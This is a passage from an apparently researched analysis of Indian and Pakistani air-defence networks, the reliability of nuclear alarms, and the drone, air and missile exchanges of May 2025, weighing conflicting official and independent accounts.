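An obvious remedy is to show everyone the same picture, and India had begun work on this well before 2019. The Air Force's Integrated Air Command and Control System (IACCS), which includes the Barnala centre, reportedly had five control centres by 2015 and has been adding more. Chinoy and Minhas write that each centre collects tracks from military and civilian radars, combines them into one picture, identifies the objects, ranks the threats and assigns targets to fighters, missiles or guns.

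Some of this automation dates from the 1980s, when Indian systems were already ranking threats, allocating weapons and calculating interceptions. The larger change is that any sensor in the network can now pass a target to any weapon, so a missile crew can engage something its own radar has not detected. People still work the consoles, identify aircraft and help the officer in charge evaluate threats. IACCS also coordinates warning and response for India's defences against ballistic missiles, so a nuclear alarm would pass through the same system as the track of a stray helicopter.

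The army's equivalent is Akashteer, a vehicle-mounted system that connects radars and anti-aircraft weapons in the field and shares its picture of the airspace with IACCS. It entered service in April 2024, and by early 2025 the army had more than 100 of a planned 455 units, according to DefStrat, a trade publication.

The Press Information Bureau's *Akashteer*, a government publicity text from May 2025, describes "automated, real-time engagement decisions" and a much lower risk of hitting friendly aircraft. It does not say whether a human must approve each shot. It also says that Akashteer stopped every projectile Pakistan fired in its drone and missile attacks that month, which would be extraordinary. Ukraine's air force, which has had far more practice, stopped 186 of 212 Russian drones on one night in September 2026 by its own count (Business Standard, *We should get a counter-UAS system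 soon*, 2026).

*Akashteer didn't roar or flash* (Bhatt, 2025), a news agency report, also credits the system with "100 per cent accuracy" and quotes an army major who supervised its operation. This is probably the same claim rather than independent confirmation, because the major's words are almost the same as the Bureau's, including the remark that Akashteer did not roar or flash but listened, calculated and struck.

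The evidence for artificial intelligence in these networks is even weaker. Republic World's *India's Silent AI-Driven Force That Thwarted Pakistani Drones, Missiles and Micro UAVs* (2025) puts AI in its headline, but the Bureau's text, which highly praises Akashteer, never mentions it. According to DefStrat, in May 2025 IACCS suggested which weapon to use and enabled "automated weapons release permissions". If this means software gave permission to fire without a human, it would be a major step, but no official account confirms it.

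Air defence can be automated without AI. Software can rank threats by fixed rules, such as treating anything fast, approaching and silent as dangerous, and engineers can read and test these rules. A program that learns to recognise attacks from examples would make mistakes that are harder to predict, and it would need many examples of real attacks, which neither country has.

Mission Sudarshan Chakra is still mostly a plan, and its use of AI is so far only an intention. Modi announced it on 15 August 2025 as a shield that by 2035 would protect military sites, hospitals, railways and places of worship, and strike back at the attacker. Indian Masterminds reported that Air Marshal Ashutosh Dixit described it as "still in the ideation phase", with AI-driven technology planned for its upper layers. Hindustan Times' *India to test-fire 3 Kusha interceptors as Mission Sudarshan Chakra acquires speed*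 (2026) reported in July that India was about to test missiles for it with ranges of 150 to 400 kilometres. At the end of November, Jagran's *S-400, कुशा और आकाश* (2026) still described India as putting the network together.

The plan to retaliate through the same system may matter more than AI. IACCS centres already use one shared picture to direct both attack and defence. A false track in that picture might only send a fighter to intercept nothing, but it could also direct a retaliatory strike at a launch site that had launched nothing.

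### Pakistan's networks

Pakistan's air force set up an Air Defence Command in 1975 and began a modernisation programme, Project Crystal, in 1976, according to Quwa's *The Growth of Pakistan’s Air Defence Environment* (2022). Second to None's *PAF’s Central Nervous System* (2024) describes how the air force's Air Operations Centre keeps an overall picture of Pakistan's airspace and plans missions.

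The army has a separate structure, Comprehensive Layered Integrated Air Defence. 24News HD's *COAS inaugurates Centre of Integrated Air Defence Battle Management* (2021) reported that a control centre for it opened that September. The following month the army put a version of the Chinese HQ-9 missile into service, and Janes noted that the missile can work as part of the structure.

According to Quwa, Pakistan's services share some sensor data, but the country has not published its full command arrangements or explained how closely the systems connect, so outsiders cannot tell whether an army missile crew would always know which aircraft belonged to the air force. If it did not, a mistake like the one at Srinagar could happen in Pakistan too.

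The Khyber Mail reports that Pakistan's air force has a fully operational electronic air defence network and equipment that can jam an enemy's satellite communications and data links. Outsiders cannot verify this report or India's claims about Akashteer. If the jamming works, it could cut Indian missile crews off from the shared air picture during a battle and leave them to decide on local information, as the crew at Srinagar did. There appears to be no public evidence on whether either Pakistani service uses AI to identify aircraft.

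Both countries have good reason to keep the details secret. Minhas, an Indian Air Force group captain, suggests that publicity in 2024 about Pakistan's command systems may have helped India choose targets in May 2025. The articles she cites include the one in Second to None.

### How often an alarm would be right

If these networks ever raised an alarm about a nuclear attack, it would probably be false, even if the equipment were excellent. An example with made-up numbers shows why. (Neither country publishes real ones.)

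Suppose that one ambiguous track in 100,000 is a nuclear attack. The system raises an alarm for 99 per cent of attacks, and also for 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks. The chance that any given alarm is right is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of tracks that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the system detects and f the share of harmless tracks that set it off. Whole numbers make this easier to follow. Out of 10 million tracks, 100 are attacks, and the system detects 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of some 10,100 alarms are right, or about 1 per cent.

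Such an alarm is still informative, because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. That increase is a strong reason to check, but the chance is still far too low to justify firing.

A second sensor can help greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. The table assumes that the second sensor is as good as the first and that officers act only when both raise an alarm.

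| Second sensor | Attacks that set off the alarm | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Fully independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Shares 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms | 98 | 110 | 47% |
| Shares 9 in 10 of them | 98 | 9,000 | 1% |

Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm an alarm raises the chance that the attack is real from 1 to 91 per cent, but it also means missing one more attack in every hundred. If only one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms has a cause that also sets off the second, the chance falls to 47 per cent. A second sensor that shares most of the first one's errors is almost useless as a check, although an officer who sees two alarms may feel much more certain.

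It is hard to know how independent real sensors are. India based its Swordfish missile-tracking radar on the Green Pine, which it also operates, and later developed an upgraded Swordfish. No public evidence shows that these radars share a fault, but two radars of related design watching the same part of the sky are more likely to make the same mistake than a radar and a heat-sensing satellite.

The chance that an alarm is right also depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. If a crisis raised the share of real attacks from one track in 100,000 to one in 1,000, an alarm from a single sensor would be right about half the time, so it is reasonable for officers to take alarms more seriously in a crisis. But radar cannot measure this starting probability. Officers have to estimate it from their beliefs about the enemy, and if they think an attack is a hundred times likelier than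 it is, they will treat an alarm with a 1 per cent chance of being right as if it had a 50 per cent chance.

Fighting also gives air defence crews more to misidentify, because it puts more drones, conventional missiles and friendly aircraft in the air. The officers at Srinagar were right that an attack had become more likely that morning, but the aircraft they were tracking was one of their own side's helicopters.

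### Would automation have saved the helicopter?

An automated network might well have prevented the 2019 helicopter loss. The information the missile crew needed was at the same base, and combining data can remove this kind of confusion between people who each know part of the truth. A network that followed the helicopter from take-off could have kept its track labelled "friendly" even with the IFF switched off, and nobody would have had to remember to call the tower. Alarm at news of an air battle would also not have affected a computer's identification of the helicopter.

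But this works only if the software receives the right data. Without a link to the tower, it would have had the same evidence as the missile crew, which was a low, slow, silent object flying towards the base. It might also have classified the helicopter as hostile, and done so faster than the crew did.

Combining data also means that a single error can reach everyone. Suppose one radar reports a false track and the network labels it hostile. The label then appears on screens at several bases, and officers who call each other to check will find that they all agree, even though they are all relying on the same radar report.

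Something similar happened in the United States on 9 November 1979, when a training scenario got into NORAD's computers. Screens there and at other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers found the error by checking the satellites and radars directly, which had detected no missiles.

Automation bias, or too much trust in the machine, weakens the human check further. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both of its crew. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft did not answer the IFF query, and the battery's crew, who had very little time, accepted the classification. A human controlled the launch but had little information beyond what the machine displayed.

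The Indian cases do not show this bias. In 2019 officers fired at an aircraft that the main network had reportedly not marked as hostile. In 2022, if Wing Commander Sharma is right, officers overrode correct warnings on a screen. Both times, people seem to have paid too little attention to their equipment. False alarms can make this worse, because an operator who has dismissed thousands of them may also dismiss a real one. Better networks could cause the opposite problem, since people have more reason to trust a system that is usually right and less practice at questioning it.

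M. V. Shashidhar writes in Business Standard that a swarm of small, low-flying drones may give a defender four minutes or less to respond, and that India is still debating whether a soldier at a forward post may fire without permission from a distant headquarters. Letting the soldier decide would save time, but it would also bypass the people at headquarters, who are the most likely to know about a friendly aircraft.

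The missile crew at Srinagar also had about four minutes, so having time to decide is not enough to prevent a mistake. Whoever approves a shot also needs information from outside the shared air picture, such as the tower's own record of departures. Stopping to check that record would do little harm when a single slow aircraft is approaching, but during a real swarm attack the delay might let some drones through.

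## The air battle and drone attacks of 7 to 9 May 2025

India blamed the Pahalgam killings of 22 April 2025 on Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, and accused the Pakistani state of backing it, which Pakistan denied. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India struck nine sites it called terrorist camps, five in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistani Punjab. Two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, lay deeper in Punjab than anything India had attacked since 1971, according to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an American reconstruction of the fighting. India stressed that it had hit no military targets. It said the strikes killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan said they killed 40 civilians.

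India says it told Pakistan over the military hotline that it would carry out no further strikes if Pakistan did not escalate, according to *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani specialists. But Pakistan's fighters had taken off as soon as the Indian aircraft appeared on radar.

### A missile with a longer reach than India thought

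Pakistan was expecting an attack. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025), a Reuters article, reports that the head of Pakistan's air force, Zaheer Sidhu, had been sleeping next to the operations room for days. He sent up J-10C fighters bought from China and told his staff to target India's French-made Rafales, its most prized fighters. Experts estimate that about 110 aircraft took part in the hour-long battle. None appears to have crossed the border.

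The J-10s carried the PL-15, a Chinese air-to-air missile. Two Indian officials told Reuters that the Rafale pilots thought they were out of reach because they believed the missile's range was about 150 kilometres, the figure usually given for the export version. Pakistani officials said the PL-15 that hit a Rafale came from about 200 kilometres away, and the Indian officials said it came from even farther. Published ranges are a poor guide in any case, because a missile flies farther when a high, fast aircraft launches it at an approaching target.

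The Indian pilots may also have had very little warning. When a fighter searches with its own radar, other aircraft can detect the signal. Pakistani officials told Reuters that they had linked sensors on the ground, in the air and in space. A Swedish-made surveillance plane, flying well back from the border, could track the Indian aircraft and pass the tracks to the J-10s through a Pakistani system called Data Link 17, so the J-10s could keep their radars off. Ladwig (2026), in *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor*, adds that the surveillance plane may have helped to guide the missiles in flight. An Indian pilot might then have detected nothing until the missile's own radar began searching for his aircraft in the last stage of its flight.

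There is good evidence that India lost aircraft. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified wreckage from a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies. France's air chief said he had seen evidence that India lost three aircraft, including a Rafale and a Russian-made Sukhoi. Pakistan claims six, and the Stimson Center found some support for up to four. Indian officers have admitted losing aircraft, but as of an August 2025 Reuters report, the government had not acknowledged losing a Rafale.

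What brought the aircraft down is less certain. India's air force denies that any PL-15 hit its target and points to unexploded ones found on Indian soil. A retired Indian general thinks ground-launched HQ-9 missiles are the more likely cause. The Stimson Center does not rule out friendly fire, which had destroyed an Indian helicopter in 2019. Pakistani officials also say they jammed Indian sensors and communications. Indian officials told Reuters that the Rafales were not blinded, but accepted that Pakistan had apparently disrupted the Sukhois. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that nobody has verified Pakistan's claims about jamming.

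The account of the misjudged range comes from anonymous officials, and India's defence and foreign ministries did not answer Reuters' questions about it. It suits both sides to some extent, because Pakistan can describe the battle as a clever ambush and India can blame an intelligence failure rather than an expensive aircraft or its pilots. Still, officials from two hostile countries independently described a shot from well beyond 150 kilometres, which makes the central claim fairly credible.

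India's defence attaché in Indonesia gave a different explanation, telling a seminar that India lost aircraft "only because of the constraint given by the political leadership", which had ruled out attacks on Pakistan's military bases and air defences. Senior commanders have denied that politicians interfered. The attaché's explanation is compatible with the one based on the wrong range figure, because planners who thought their aircraft were out of range would have seen less need to attack Pakistan's air defences first, and may have thought a restrained attack was safer than it was.

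The fighting could have ended that day, since India had hit its targets and Pakistan had shot down Indian jets. The Stimson Center infers that Pakistan's leaders did not think shooting down the jets was enough to deter another attack. *Operational Shock* (Niazi, 2026), written for the Pakistani think tank CASS, argues that India misjudged Pakistan's resolve as well as the missile. If India expected its choice of targets to prevent retaliation, it misjudged how Pakistan would see the strikes, because Pakistan regarded any strike across the border as an escalation.

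### Two accounts of the same nights

The daylight hours of 7 May were fairly quiet. By the next morning, India and Pakistan were giving conflicting accounts of the fighting. In the table, India's account comes mostly from official briefings, including the Press Information Bureau's *Pakistan's Bid to Escalate Negated* (2025) and, for the second night, a statement reported in The Quint's *Pakistan Unsuccessfully Targeted 36 Locations Using 300-400 Drones* (2025). The Stimson Center and McClafferty relay Pakistan's account.

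| Date | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Pakistan-backed gunmen started the crisis at Pahalgam | Pakistan had no part in the killings, which may have been staged to justify an attack |
| Early on 7 May | India hit nine terrorist camps and no military targets | India attacked without provocation, and Pakistan shot down its jets in self-defence |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan sent drones and missiles at military targets in 15 places | Pakistan launched no such attack |
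| Morning of 8 May | India replied by striking air-defence radars and systems | India attacked again, injuring four soldiers and killing a civilian |
| Night of 8–9 May | Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places, and India struck four air-defence sites in reply | Pakistan still launched nothing, and shot down 48 Indian drones by midday |

India called its strikes of 8 May a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity" to a Pakistani attack. Pakistan denied the attack, and anyone who believed the denial would have thought India had nothing to respond to. Pakistan's military spokesman said that India had "lost the plot".

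Videos, witnesses and debris show that Indian crews fired anti-aircraft guns and missiles on both nights. This proves that the crews thought they were under attack, but not that an attack took place. In the Indian Ministry of External Affairs' *Transcript of Special Briefing on Operation Sindoor* (2025), officials cite debris from several places as proof of the Pakistani attacks. But the Stimson Center found no pictures taken in India on the mornings of 8 or 9 May that showed drone debris. It also concluded that some of the "Pakistani missile" debris in early Indian reports probably came from India's own air-defence missiles.

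Pakistan very probably did send drones, despite its denial, though it is much harder to say how many. If the denial were true, either India invented two nights of attacks or its crews fired at nothing across much of the country's north and west. By 9 May India had also named one of the drones, the Turkish-made Songar. Grare (2025), in *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, treats the attacks as fact, as do Ladwig and McClafferty.

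In that case, the Pakistani leaders who ordered the attacks knew that India was replying to something. Their government's denial misled the public, and probably many officials and politicians, which increased the pressure on the leaders. Some members of Pakistan's elite complained privately on 8 May that the government should have hit back the night before. Having denied the attacks, the government could not say that it had already retaliated. Even Pakistanis who believed India's account may not have thought the exchange was equal, because India had struck targets in Karachi and Lahore, the country's two largest cities, in return for drones sent at much smaller places.

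If Pakistan was telling the truth, India's air-defence network produced a false signal on a huge scale, and India attacked radars in Pakistan because of it. On the morning of 8 May, other governments could not easily have known whether Pakistan was telling the truth. A call between the two armies might have helped, but McClafferty's chronology lists hotline contacts only on 7 and 10 May.

### Why drones are hard to interpret

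Indian newspapers later reported that most of the Pakistani drones were cheap and basic, with armed and surveillance drones flying among them. An air-defence crew cannot easily tell from a small radar echo whether a drone carries a camera, explosives or nothing. India seems to have mixed its drones in the same way on 8 May. People in Pakistan found the remains of Banshees, British-made target drones that probably served as decoys for India's armed ones.

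A drone with no payload can still help an attacker find air defences. Ladwig thinks Pakistan sent the waves partly to make Indian crews switch on their radars, so that Pakistani listening equipment could locate the radars. He reports that the crews used their radars sparingly, relied more on cameras, intercepted signals and reports from civilians, and reportedly shot at many of the small drones with old anti-aircraft guns. This probably protected the radars, but a crew with its radar off knows less about what it is shooting at.

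On 9 May Indian officials said that Pakistan was using drones to test India's defences and gather intelligence, but also that an armed drone had tried to hit an army station in Punjab. Grare likewise thinks that both countries used drones to probe each other's defences. But a French summary of a Swiss study, Theatrum Belli's *Guerre indo-pakistanaise*, says that Pakistan also meant to hit air bases, and that it sent cruise missiles along with the drones. A failed attack and a successful reconnaissance flight can look the same from the ground, but reconnaissance suggests that a larger attack may follow.

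Drone flights are easier to deny because there is no pilot to capture. In 2019 Pakistan showed the world a captured Indian airman, and India could hardly deny that he had been there. A drone leaves only wreckage, which the other side can call fake or old, and if it does little damage there may be few independent witnesses to what it was doing.

### What a destroyed radar means to the other side

India reportedly used two Israeli-made loitering munitions, the Harpy and the newer Harop, to strike Pakistan's air defences. The Harpy finds a radar by following its signal and dives into it. India said it had "neutralised" a radar at Lahore on 8 May and destroyed another the following night. Pakistan admitted "partial damage" to equipment on the first day. Ladwig adds that India attacked radars at Chunian and Pasrur, both in Punjab, and that published images suggest damage there.

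A country that loses a radar loses warning time, especially against missiles that fly low. Because the Earth is curved, a radar can see a target only out to a distance of roughly

d ≈ 4.1(√h + √H)

where d is in kilometres, and h and H are the heights in metres of the radar's antenna and the target. A radar with its antenna 25 metres up can detect a missile at 40,000 feet from about 470 kilometres away, if it is powerful enough. If the missile flies at 100 metres, the distance falls to about 60 kilometres, which a BrahMos covers in roughly a minute. To track low missiles, an air force therefore needs many radars whose coverage overlaps, and destroying one can open a gap.

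Without radars that could detect the stray BrahMos of March 2022 across the border, Pakistan would have had about four minutes of warning instead of seven. The missile flew high, so this is only a rough guide to the warning time lost without such radars.

Air forces often destroy radars at the start of a campaign so that their aircraft can attack other targets more safely. India did not attack Pakistan's radars on 7 May, apparently to show restraint, and it lost aircraft. When it began attacking them on 8 May, it could sincerely call this a limited reply, but as the Stimson Center points out, each success also made a larger Indian attack easier. Ladwig argues that India wanted to weaken the defences only enough to reduce its risks, not to win control of the sky. Pakistani commanders could not have known this on 9 May. Early on 10 May, India fired missiles at their air bases, so anyone in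 Pakistan who had interpreted the radar strikes as preparation for a larger attack was right, whether or not India had planned it from the start.

The same radars would presumably also help warn Pakistan of an attack on its nuclear forces. Analysts call this sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces "entanglement". If India attacked the radars to protect its pilots, the attack could look like the first step towards destroying Pakistan's nuclear weapons. No public evidence shows that Pakistani leaders interpreted the strikes of 8 and 9 May this way.

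### Did drones keep the fighting limited?

Grare describes drones as the least escalatory option, below fighter jets or missiles. The events of these two days give his view some support. Pakistan's drones did very little damage, and the longer-range attacks seem to have killed fewer people than the shelling along the Line of Control, where more than 50 died during the conflict. India says it lost no pilots, so no captured airman increased tensions, as one had in 2019.

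Without drones, Pakistan would probably have had to choose on the night of 7 May between waiting, sending aircraft and firing ballistic missiles. Waiting would have been safer than using drones, but sending aircraft or firing ballistic missiles would have been more dangerous. McClafferty also finds that both governments escalated mainly on purpose and believed they could control the process, which counts against the idea that drones led them to escalate unintentionally.

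Ladwig takes nearly the opposite view and calls drones "a central escalatory dynamic". Because each attack cost little, the two sides could make many of them, and each one gave the other side a reason to respond. By the evening of 9 May, before the big missile strikes began, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had phoned Modi to warn of "a high probability for dramatic escalation". His warning was based on unpublished American intelligence, so it does not show that the drones caused that risk.

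The drones seem to have delayed the exchange of missiles by about two days, giving diplomats useful time. But a small attack is reassuring only if both sides agree that it happened and that it was small, and on 8 May India and Pakistan agreed on neither point. Pakistan might have made the exchange safer by admitting that it had sent drones, since India's strikes would then have been easier to recognise as a reply, although an admission could also have led India to hit harder.

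### Revisions in 2026, and the quarrel over them

Early accounts left it unclear whether Pakistan had shot down the aircraft that carried out the strikes of 7 May. According to a 2026 book by the military historian Tom Cooper and colleagues, which Ladwig cites, Pakistan failed to intercept those aircraft and instead hit others patrolling in Indian airspace. This would make the mistake about the PL-15 more important, because pilots patrolling over their own country depend on distance for their safety and would have had the most reason to trust the figure of 150 kilometres.

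The military historian Adrien Fontanellaz gives the most detailed account of the drone attacks in a study published by the Swiss research centre CHPM in January 2026. He estimates that Pakistan sent more than 300 drones on the first night and about 600 on the second. If he is right, India's own figure of 300 to 400 for the second night was too low. He also describes India's attacks on air defences as a discreet campaign that destroyed missile batteries as well as radars. That is more than two replies in kind, so on his account Pakistani commanders had better grounds for fearing a larger attack than India's briefings suggested. According to Theatrum Belli's summary, India's politicians set only general aims and left the armed forces to manage escalation, which contradicts the attaché's complaint about political constraints.

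ThePrint reports that a former Swiss chief of staff served on the committee that reviewed the study, and that Fontanellaz concluded that India could strike at will by the end. Pakistani analysts object strongly. Bilal (2026), in *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, also written for CASS, says that the study amplifies India's version and declares an Indian victory in the air while admitting that damage and claims are hard to check. A later American article, Small Wars Journal's *Airpower Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), judges the air war in Pakistan's favour. Fontanellaz also contributed to a volume from an Indian air-power institute, CAPSS (2026), but this is weak evidence of bias because the volume appeared in May, four months after his study.

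Bilal's criticism is more persuasive about who won than about whether the drones flew, but it is still a reason to treat the numbers with caution. Pakistan says it launched no drones before the night of 9 May, so any count of earlier drones has to rely heavily on Indian reports.

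## The missile strikes of 10 May 2025 and the doubt about their warheads

On the night of 9 May the fighting moved from drones to larger missiles. India fired cruise missiles and other long-range weapons at air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistan fired ballistic missiles at India. According to McClafferty, two nuclear-armed states had never before attacked each other's territory with missiles. All the warheads were conventional, but the officers tracking the missiles could not be sure of that until the warheads exploded.

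The two governments dispute the order of events, and each says it was replying to the other. Most of the times below come from the Stimson Center and BusinessWorld's *How India and Pakistan pulled back from the brink*, a Reuters reconstruction based on more than a dozen interviews. All times are in Pakistani time, half an hour behind India's.

| Pakistani time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 9 p.m. | US Vice President Vance phones Modi |
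| Some time after 11:30 p.m. | India intercepts a missile near Sirsa, in Haryana |
| 10 May, 1:45 a.m. | Pakistan's military spokesman says that six Indian missiles have landed in India |
| 2:09 a.m. | A resident of Rawalpindi hears the first explosion at Nur Khan air base |
| By 5 a.m. | Pakistan announces attacks on Indian air bases |
| 7:30 a.m. | Pakistan's military says that the prime minister has called a meeting of the NCA |
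| About 8 a.m. | Washington says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 10:30 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister says that no NCA meeting is scheduled |
| 3 p.m. | The two armies' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs) agree to a ceasefire |

Indian officials say that Pakistan attacked at least 26 places that night and that India struck in response. Pakistan says it attacked only after India had hit its bases. The interception near Sirsa supports India's version if the missile was a Fatah-II, a Pakistani short-range ballistic missile, as Indian newspapers reported. But the timelines conflict. Indian officials said that fast missiles began arriving at their air bases after 1:40 a.m. Indian time, while McClafferty says India's attack on Pakistan began at 1:40. The Stimson Center doubts that either side could have been sure "whose turn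 it was".

At 1:45 a.m., the spokesman announced that five of the six missiles had fallen on Amritsar and one on Adampur, both in Indian Punjab. The Stimson Center found no evidence for this. It suggests that Pakistan may have wanted an excuse to fire ballistic missiles, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack. If officers misread something, it may have been India's air defence. Pakistan says that India had an S-400, a long-range Russian air-defence system, at Adampur. On radar, the system's interceptors might have looked like missiles that took off from Adampur and fell short. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, but Mian and colleagues warned in 2003 that one side might mistake the other's interceptors for an attack.

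India named 11 targets, including seven air bases and three radar sites. Satellite photographs confirm strikes at most of the air bases. Lewis judged that the bases had suffered some damage, "but not of the sort that would disable them". Pakistan said it had done major damage to 15 Indian air bases. The Stimson Center found no pictures of such damage, and thinks that India probably intercepted most or all of Pakistan's ballistic missiles, or that they missed. India admitted "limited damage" at four places.

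### Nur Khan and the nuclear headquarters nearby

Nur Khan is in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, a 20-minute drive from Islamabad. The base and the headquarters of the SPD, which manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, are both in the Chaklala military district. They are just over a mile apart, according to BusinessWorld.

A resident and two Pakistani security officials said at least two missiles and some drones hit the base. One of the officials said the strikes damaged two roofs and the hangar of a refuelling aircraft, which was in the air at the time. A senior Indian officer said India had hit an operations command centre.

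India seems to have chosen the base partly for its location. The air marshal who described the strikes to the press named the base, paused and said, "Mind you: Chaklala is Islamabad." A former Indian officer told McClafferty that, by hitting a target so close to the nuclear headquarters, India was showing that it could reach any part of Pakistan. Other former officers insisted that India had not been attacking nuclear facilities, and the Stimson Center says that India may have been knocking on doors, but "remained several doors away from the nuclear one". India could still have threatened the nuclear headquarters without attacking it, by hitting something close to it.

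McClafferty considers the strike on Nur Khan the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis, because Pakistan could have taken it as a sign that India was able to destroy its nuclear command. There is little evidence of what Pakistan's leaders actually thought. Indian media reported that Indian intelligence had intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about further attacks on their command system. This would be important if true, but it also suits India's claim that the strikes frightened Pakistan into a ceasefire. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told Reuters that the attack on Nur Khan had left Pakistan no option but to retaliate, because the base is close to the capital. He did not mention the Strategic Plans Division (SPD).

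Some of the other bases may also have had nuclear roles. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) says that the aircraft most likely to carry Pakistan's nuclear bombs are its old Mirage fighters, which fly from Masroor, near Karachi, and Rafiqui, in Punjab. India listed Rafiqui among its targets, although no published image shows damage there. Masroor was not among the eleven, but Pakistan later advertised contracts to repair strike damage there. India also cratered a runway at Sargodha, which hosts F-16s that analysts once thought had a nuclear role.

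SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) likewise says that India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. It adds that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

This is a practical example of entanglement. Pakistan's nuclear-capable aircraft share runways with its conventional ones, so India could hardly attack the air force seriously without hitting some of those runways. The nuclear bombs were probably elsewhere. Kristensen and colleagues think that any meant for the F-16s at Sargodha would be in a storage complex about 10 kilometres away. A strike on the runway would not have destroyed them, but it could have stopped aircraft from taking off with them.

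The Kirana Hills, long associated with Pakistan's nuclear programme, are also near Sargodha. India's air force denied in May 2025 that it had targeted them, and Kristensen and colleagues guessed that an explosion seen there might have been unintentional. General Chauhan's statement in 2026 that an Indian drone had hit the hills by mistake suggests that this guess was right. If so, India accidentally struck a site with nuclear associations during the crisis, and neither government treated the strike as an attack on nuclear weapons, though false rumours of a radiation leak spread among the public.

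### The announced meeting and the ceasefire

The NCA decides on nuclear use, so the news that it was about to meet was the most open nuclear signal of the crisis. Three hours later the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told a television news channel by phone that no meeting was scheduled. He also said of nuclear use, "we should treat it as a very distant possibility".

Accounts still differ on whether the NCA met. Kristensen and colleagues say that the prime minister reportedly convened it, but also cite Asif's denial. The Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar says that it did not meet. In *Stability under Pressure* (2026), she interprets this as deliberate restraint and attributes the story to early reporting and rumour. But Reuters attributed the announcement to Pakistan's military, so it was more than a rumour.

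According to the Stimson Center, Pakistan's leaders probably reversed course because they wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. The announcement may have prompted the call between Rubio and Munir, although it is unclear which came first. Michael Kugelman, an American specialist on South Asia, told Reuters that the announcement may have been an indirect request for outside mediation. That could also explain the reversal, since the request would have succeeded within hours and a meeting would only have added to the danger.

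If Pakistan never intended to hold the meeting, the announcement was a false signal of a step towards nuclear use. Pakistan may have meant it for Washington, but India heard it too, and Indian commanders could reasonably have wondered whether Pakistan was also moving warheads. There is no public evidence that they changed the readiness of India's nuclear forces in response.

Rubio acted as go-between for the ceasefire. Dar says Rubio told him that India was ready to stop, while an Indian official says Rubio told India's foreign minister that Pakistan was ready to stop. Rubio may have said both, which would have let each government present the ceasefire as the other's idea.

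The direct line between the armies worked less well. Pakistan's DGMO called at 8:45 a.m., but his Indian counterpart did not answer. India says he was in meetings, though the Stimson Center thinks New Delhi was probably still deciding what he should say. They spoke at 12:45 p.m. and agreed on the ceasefire in a second call at 3 p.m. An Indian journalist close to Modi's government reported another call, shortly after 10 a.m., in which Pakistan raised fears of an imminent attack on the port of Karachi. No attack came. India had warships at sea to the south as a threat, so Pakistan may have mistaken a show of force for the start of an attack, or India may have been preparing one and called it off.

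### What alarmed Washington

The day before he called Modi, Vance said publicly that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". CNN reported that the administration changed its mind on the morning of 9 May, American time, because of "alarming intelligence". According to a summary by Nukta, a Pakistani news site, officials would not say what the intelligence was.

The strike on Nur Khan may explain why Rubio stayed on the phone through the night, but it cannot explain Vance's call to Modi, which came about five hours before the first explosion there. The Express Tribune's *Indian attack on Nur Khan base prompted US intervention* (2025) summarises one of several later explanations, a New York Times report that the strike had prompted the Americans to intervene.

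ThePrint's *Trump feared India could arm BrahMos with nuclear warhead to target Pakistan* relays a Wall Street Journal report from August 2025. American intelligence, which considered BrahMos missiles capable of carrying nuclear warheads, had reportedly learned that India was firing them. Officials said President Trump feared that India might put a nuclear warhead on one if the crisis got out of control, or that Pakistan might use a nuclear weapon. This explanation fits the timing, because debris suggests India had used the BrahMos as early as 7 May. A White House official would not say whether the missile had prompted the concern.

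Modi's account is simpler. He said Vance had warned him of a "major offensive" by Pakistan, according to Northeast Herald's *Trump feels cheated as he did not get credit for India-Pak truce*. American satellites may have seen Fatah missile launchers moving into position a few hours before Pakistan fired the missiles. The Stimson Center considers this possibility, but doubts that preparations to fire conventional missiles would have been enough to change American policy so suddenly. It notes that the United States probably watches for changes in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and that such changes have drawn it into earlier crises.

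Modi's account is the only one from a person who was on the call, and the attack he describes did take place. But he doesn't mention any nuclear danger, an omission that suits a government that says it will not give in to nuclear threats and denies American mediation. Preparations for a conventional attack seem the most likely trigger, and American officials were probably worried about nuclear weapons because of what they thought might follow. Only the intelligence could show whether Pakistan had also done something with its warheads.

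### Thirty to forty-five seconds

The best-known statement about the danger that night came nearly two months later from Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* (2025) reports that he told a Pakistani television channel that when India fired a BrahMos at Nur Khan, Pakistan's military had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether it might have a nuclear warhead. He added that people on the Pakistani side could have misunderstood, which could have started a nuclear war.

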